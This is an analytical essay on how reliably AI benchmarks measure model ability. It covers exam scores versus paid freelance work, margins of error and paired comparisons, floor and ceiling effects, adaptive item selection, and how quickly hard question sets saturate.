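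Solving an open problem may not take a model outside its training distribution, because familiar methods can produce a new answer. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the best AI results so far had applied known techniques. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper introduces a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers with a given property), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This resembles the polynomial question that combined two separately taught skills, though at a far higher level. Such results are strong evidence of generalisation to new combinations of ideas, but not evidence that a high score in chemistry or law would carry over in the same way, because a proof can be checked far more reliably than most work in those fields.

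### Exams and paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. Current models score much lower on this benchmark than on hard question sets.

| Model | Hard question set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
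| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% on HLE-Diamond, without tools | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% on HLE, with tools | 41.3% |

The HLE-Diamond score comes from *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question. The other figures come from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

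Opus scores 47 points lower on work projects than on exams, but the size of this gap has no clear meaning. Harder exam questions or easier projects would change it without any change in the model. For the same reason, 8 points on WinoGrande could correspond to 80 on a harder benchmark.

The marking rules also differ. An HLE question needs one correct short answer, while a project can fail because of one bad part. Suppose, as an illustration, that a project has 15 steps that must all go well, and that the steps succeed independently. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of projects, and one that gets each step right 94% of the time would complete about 40%. A model can therefore be highly reliable on each step and still score low on projects, and a small gain in reliability can nearly double its score.

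The two exam scores are not comparable with each other either, because Fable had tools and the sets contain different questions. Comparisons within the Index are safer. Fable completed about twice as many projects to a professional standard as Opus, which tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

The best Index score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to Fable's 41.3% in November 2026. The best HLE score rose from about 8% in early 2025 to 74.2%, though tools may account for part of that rise. These gains are evidence against the idea that models improved only at exams, but both scores could also have risen because developers worked on exam questions and freelance tasks separately.

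The Index measures Opus's work against a professional's, and on roughly four projects in five it fell short. Opus therefore could not replace freelancers on most such projects, despite scoring 68% on HLE-Diamond. HLE's makers never claimed that such a score would mean it could.

A proper test of whether HLE predicts performance on paid work would give perhaps 20 models from several developers, released within a few months of each other, the same version of HLE and the same Index projects with the same tools. If the models with higher HLE scores also completed more projects, HLE would be useful for choosing between current models. Scores from two Claude models on different versions of HLE are not enough to show whether it is.

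## How precise is the score, and how long does the set stay useful?

A buyer would learn little from testing twenty models if luck could easily reverse the order of their scores. Luck affects a score because the model may answer the same question differently on another try, and because the test's makers could have written other questions that happened to suit it better or worse.

### The margin around one score

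The standard error measures the combined effect of both. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are independent draws from one population, then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors above or below the score. For a model that scores 95% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the margin is about 3 points, or six questions. For a model that scores 8% on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), it is about 1.1 points. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives this same margin for o1.

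The formula works badly for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that it usually makes the margin far too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. For a model that solves 42 of the 43 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, the formula gives a range of 93% to 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that cannot exceed 100%, runs from 88% to 99.6%.

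Related questions also make the true error larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get all its questions wrong, so the questions are not independent. Allowing for this tripled the standard error. HLE's questions have less in common, but nearly 1,000 people wrote the 2,500 questions, and a model may tend to get several questions from the same specialist all right or all wrong. HLE's published margins match the simple formula, so they may be slightly too narrow. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

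### What repeated attempts can fix

Asking each question several times reduces the luck in the answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. Let v be the variance, across questions, of the model's chance of success, and w the average variance of a single answer. With K attempts per question, Miller shows that

SE² = (v + w/K) / n.

Suppose the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes v = 1/12 and w = 1/6. The table gives the standard errors for 198 questions, in percentage points. The middle column leaves out v because it is for readers who care only about these particular questions.

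| Attempts per question | Error for these 198 questions | Error for the population they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 |

Making the model's answers less random is no substitute for repeating the questions. On true-or-false questions, a model with no randomness always gives its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of success becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. In this example, w falls to zero but v triples to 1/4. The total error is the same as for one ordinary attempt at each question, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

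Even the last column covers only questions that the same process would produce. The formula gives no margin for a claim about graduate science in general based on a GPQA score, because nobody drew GPQA's questions at random from graduate science. The error it leaves out can be much larger than the margin it gives. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, although the margin due to chance on 10,000 images is at most one point.

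### Comparing two models

Each model's own margin of error is a poor guide to which of two models is better. Suppose model A scores 50% on HLE and model B scores 48%. If each had answered a different set of 2,500 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 2.8 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be luck.

But both models answered the same questions, and a question that both solve or both fail gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose A alone solves 225 questions and B alone solves 175. The standard error of the difference is then

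√(225 + 175 − (225 − 175)² / 2,500) / 2,500 ≈ 0.8 points,

and the margin is 1.6 points. A's lead is now larger than its margin. This paired comparison costs nothing extra, but it requires the results for each question, which developers seldom publish alongside the overall score.

Miller also calculates the smallest true difference that a paired comparison on 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. Assuming that each model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly, as before, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, Miller gets 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 with ten. However, Miller uses 1/9 for a variance that should be 1/12 under those assumptions, and correcting it gives 12.9 and 6.8 points. On HLE's 2,500 questions, one attempt each would detect a difference of about 3.6 points. Real comparisons may detect smaller differences, because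 the assumptions imply that the models disagree on 42% of questions, and real models may disagree less often.

A check on developers' honesty shows how ignoring the pairing makes a comparison less sensitive. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own test results and found no significant differences. Seven developers had reported the scores themselves, and for Mistral, Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. But with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, the method could have missed an exaggeration of 4 to 6 points. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores gave higher ones than Epoch AI measured, which would happen by luck about one time in sixteen. Both sets of scores used the same questions, and much of the standard error came from the choice of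 questions, so a paired comparison could have detected smaller gaps. The results are still good evidence against large exaggerations.

### Floors and ceilings

At release, GPT-4o solved about 68 of HLE's questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 103. At least 93% of the set must therefore have been questions that both models failed, which could not help to rank them. This is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem when nearly every model solves nearly every question.

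GPQA Diamond now has a ceiling effect. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of September 1, 2026, 1.5 points separated the top five models, a difference of three questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, still ranked first. Claude Fable 5.1, which led Artificial Analysis's combined index that week, shared seventh place. The top model missed only about nine questions, and some of those may have faulty official answers, so the ranking of the best models depends on very few questions.

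Under the logistic model of difficulty, the information that one attempt at a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the question. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so one question at 50% gives about as much information as five at 95%.

The margin of error in percentage points is narrowest near 0% and 100%, but a point represents a larger difference in ability there. On the logit scale, which accounts for this, the standard error for 198 equally hard questions is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.33 at 95%.

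Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* that Claude Opus and Qwen Plus score almost the same on GPQA (91.3% and 90.4%) but are more than 20 points apart on SuperGPQA. They interpret the larger gap as a difference in ability that GPQA's ceiling had hidden. That may be right, but SuperGPQA covers 285 disciplines, so the gap may instead reflect Claude's broader knowledge.

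### Questions matched to the model

To avoid floors and ceilings, Wang and colleagues propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for questions that a given model passes about half the time. They applied it to four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with a user who is wrong.

1. Combine a plain request with complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection.
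2. Have nine reference models attempt each combination 40 times, and keep those that at least one model passes 20% to 80% of the time.
3. Estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item, so that the chance of passing depends only on the gap between them.
4. Test a new model on the items closest to its estimated ability, updating the estimate after each one.
5. If the new model is outside the reference models' range, search for combinations that it passes about half the time, then give these to the reference models to place them on the same scale.

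The search generally found harder items for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 across the nine reference models, but it was less accurate for some individual models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B passed about half of its attempts at the harmful-request items found for it, while the common scale predicted 83%. A single ability score evidently doesn't capture everything that makes an item hard for that model.

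The method is also least certain for models far stronger than the reference group, where it is most needed. Falcon-H1R-7B was much better at refusing harmful requests than any of the nine reference models, whose abilities ran from −0.76 to 1.05. Its estimated ability was 4.91 after step 4 and between 3.1 and 3.3 after step 5. The stated standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05 are calculated as if the new items' difficulties were known. But even the best reference model would pass an item of difficulty 3.28 in only about four of its 40 attempts, which is too few passes to estimate the difficulty well.

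The reference models have 4 to 72 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not try the method on expert questions. A program can make an instruction harder by adding another constraint, but a harder chemistry question needs a new, verified answer, and the audits of HLE and FrontierMath found that experts often get such answers wrong. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the language models they use to write and judge many of the items may introduce biases that repeated attempts don't remove.

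### From near zero to the ceiling

Hard sets have not stayed hard for long.

| Set | Early score | Latest score or status |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (November 2023) | 95.5% (September 2026) |
| HLE | about 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | | OpenAI stopped treating it as useful (February 2026) |

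The technology news site QbitAI reports the FrontierMath scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored the 97.6%, and Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond and no longer runs it on new models, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index the same month.

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and automated tests check whether each fix works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The set became less useful because of these flaws, not because models had mastered fixing bugs.

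Some of these series combine scores obtained under different conditions. The 8% on HLE was without tools and the 74.2% was with them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, according to the blogger ddxgz in *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*. If tools also raised Claude Fable 5.2's score by about 8 points, they explain only a small part of the 66-point rise. HLE's questions changed too, and Scale AI lists results from before April 2025 separately as "HLE-preview", although models scored about the same on both versions.

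FrontierMath's corrections matter more. Suppose a third of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, as in the benchmark as a whole, and no model could match their answers. A score of 5% on the old version would then correspond to about 7.5% on the corrected one, a trivial difference. But a model that scores 97.6% on the corrected version would have scored only about 65% on the old one. Without the corrections, the set would probably have seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement even after the best models had solved almost all of its solvable problems.

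### A study of sixty benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, most of them chosen because developers often report them. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They call it stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that score.

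To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by its standard error, call the result R, and calculate

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). HLE had an index of 0.22, with 11.4 points between the first- and fifth-ranked models.

Two choices in how the index is calculated make the count of 29 less reliable. First, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. HLE's 2,500 questions therefore count as 50, which makes its standard error about seven times larger. When they used the full number instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Second, the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling,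 so a high value can mean either saturation or stagnation. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%.

Larger test sets were less saturated in the study, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Sets curated by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

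Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests and rejected the idea that public ones saturate faster. But they compared 56 public tests with only four private ones, which is too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, for instance, the true rate for private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy is not enough to prevent saturation, since scores on FrontierMath's top tier rose from about 5% to nearly full marks in 14 months with almost all its problems unpublished.

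### Fixed sets and rolling sets

The organisers of a rolling set, such as Phan and colleagues' planned HLE-Rolling, periodically replace some of its questions. New questions have had less time to leak, and the organisers can also correct errors and add harder questions.

Each update makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose model A scores 60% on the first version, and a year later model B scores 58% on the second. If A would score only 52% on the second version, the new questions are harder and B is the better model. Finding this out requires retesting A, which its developer may have withdrawn by then. The problem would be worse if the organisers again kept only questions that current models fail, because every update would push scores back down.

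Keeping some old questions in each version would help link the scales, much as the reference items do in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. These questions would have to stay private, because otherwise they would be the most likely to leak. There would also have to be enough of them, because a link based on 200 questions would have an error of a few points.

New questions don't guarantee a useful ranking. LiveBench updates its questions regularly, yet its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other. A regularly updated set is better for comparing this year's models if its questions are hard enough to separate them. A fixed set is better for measuring progress over several years, until the best scores approach the ceiling. After that, it is still useful for testing weaker models.
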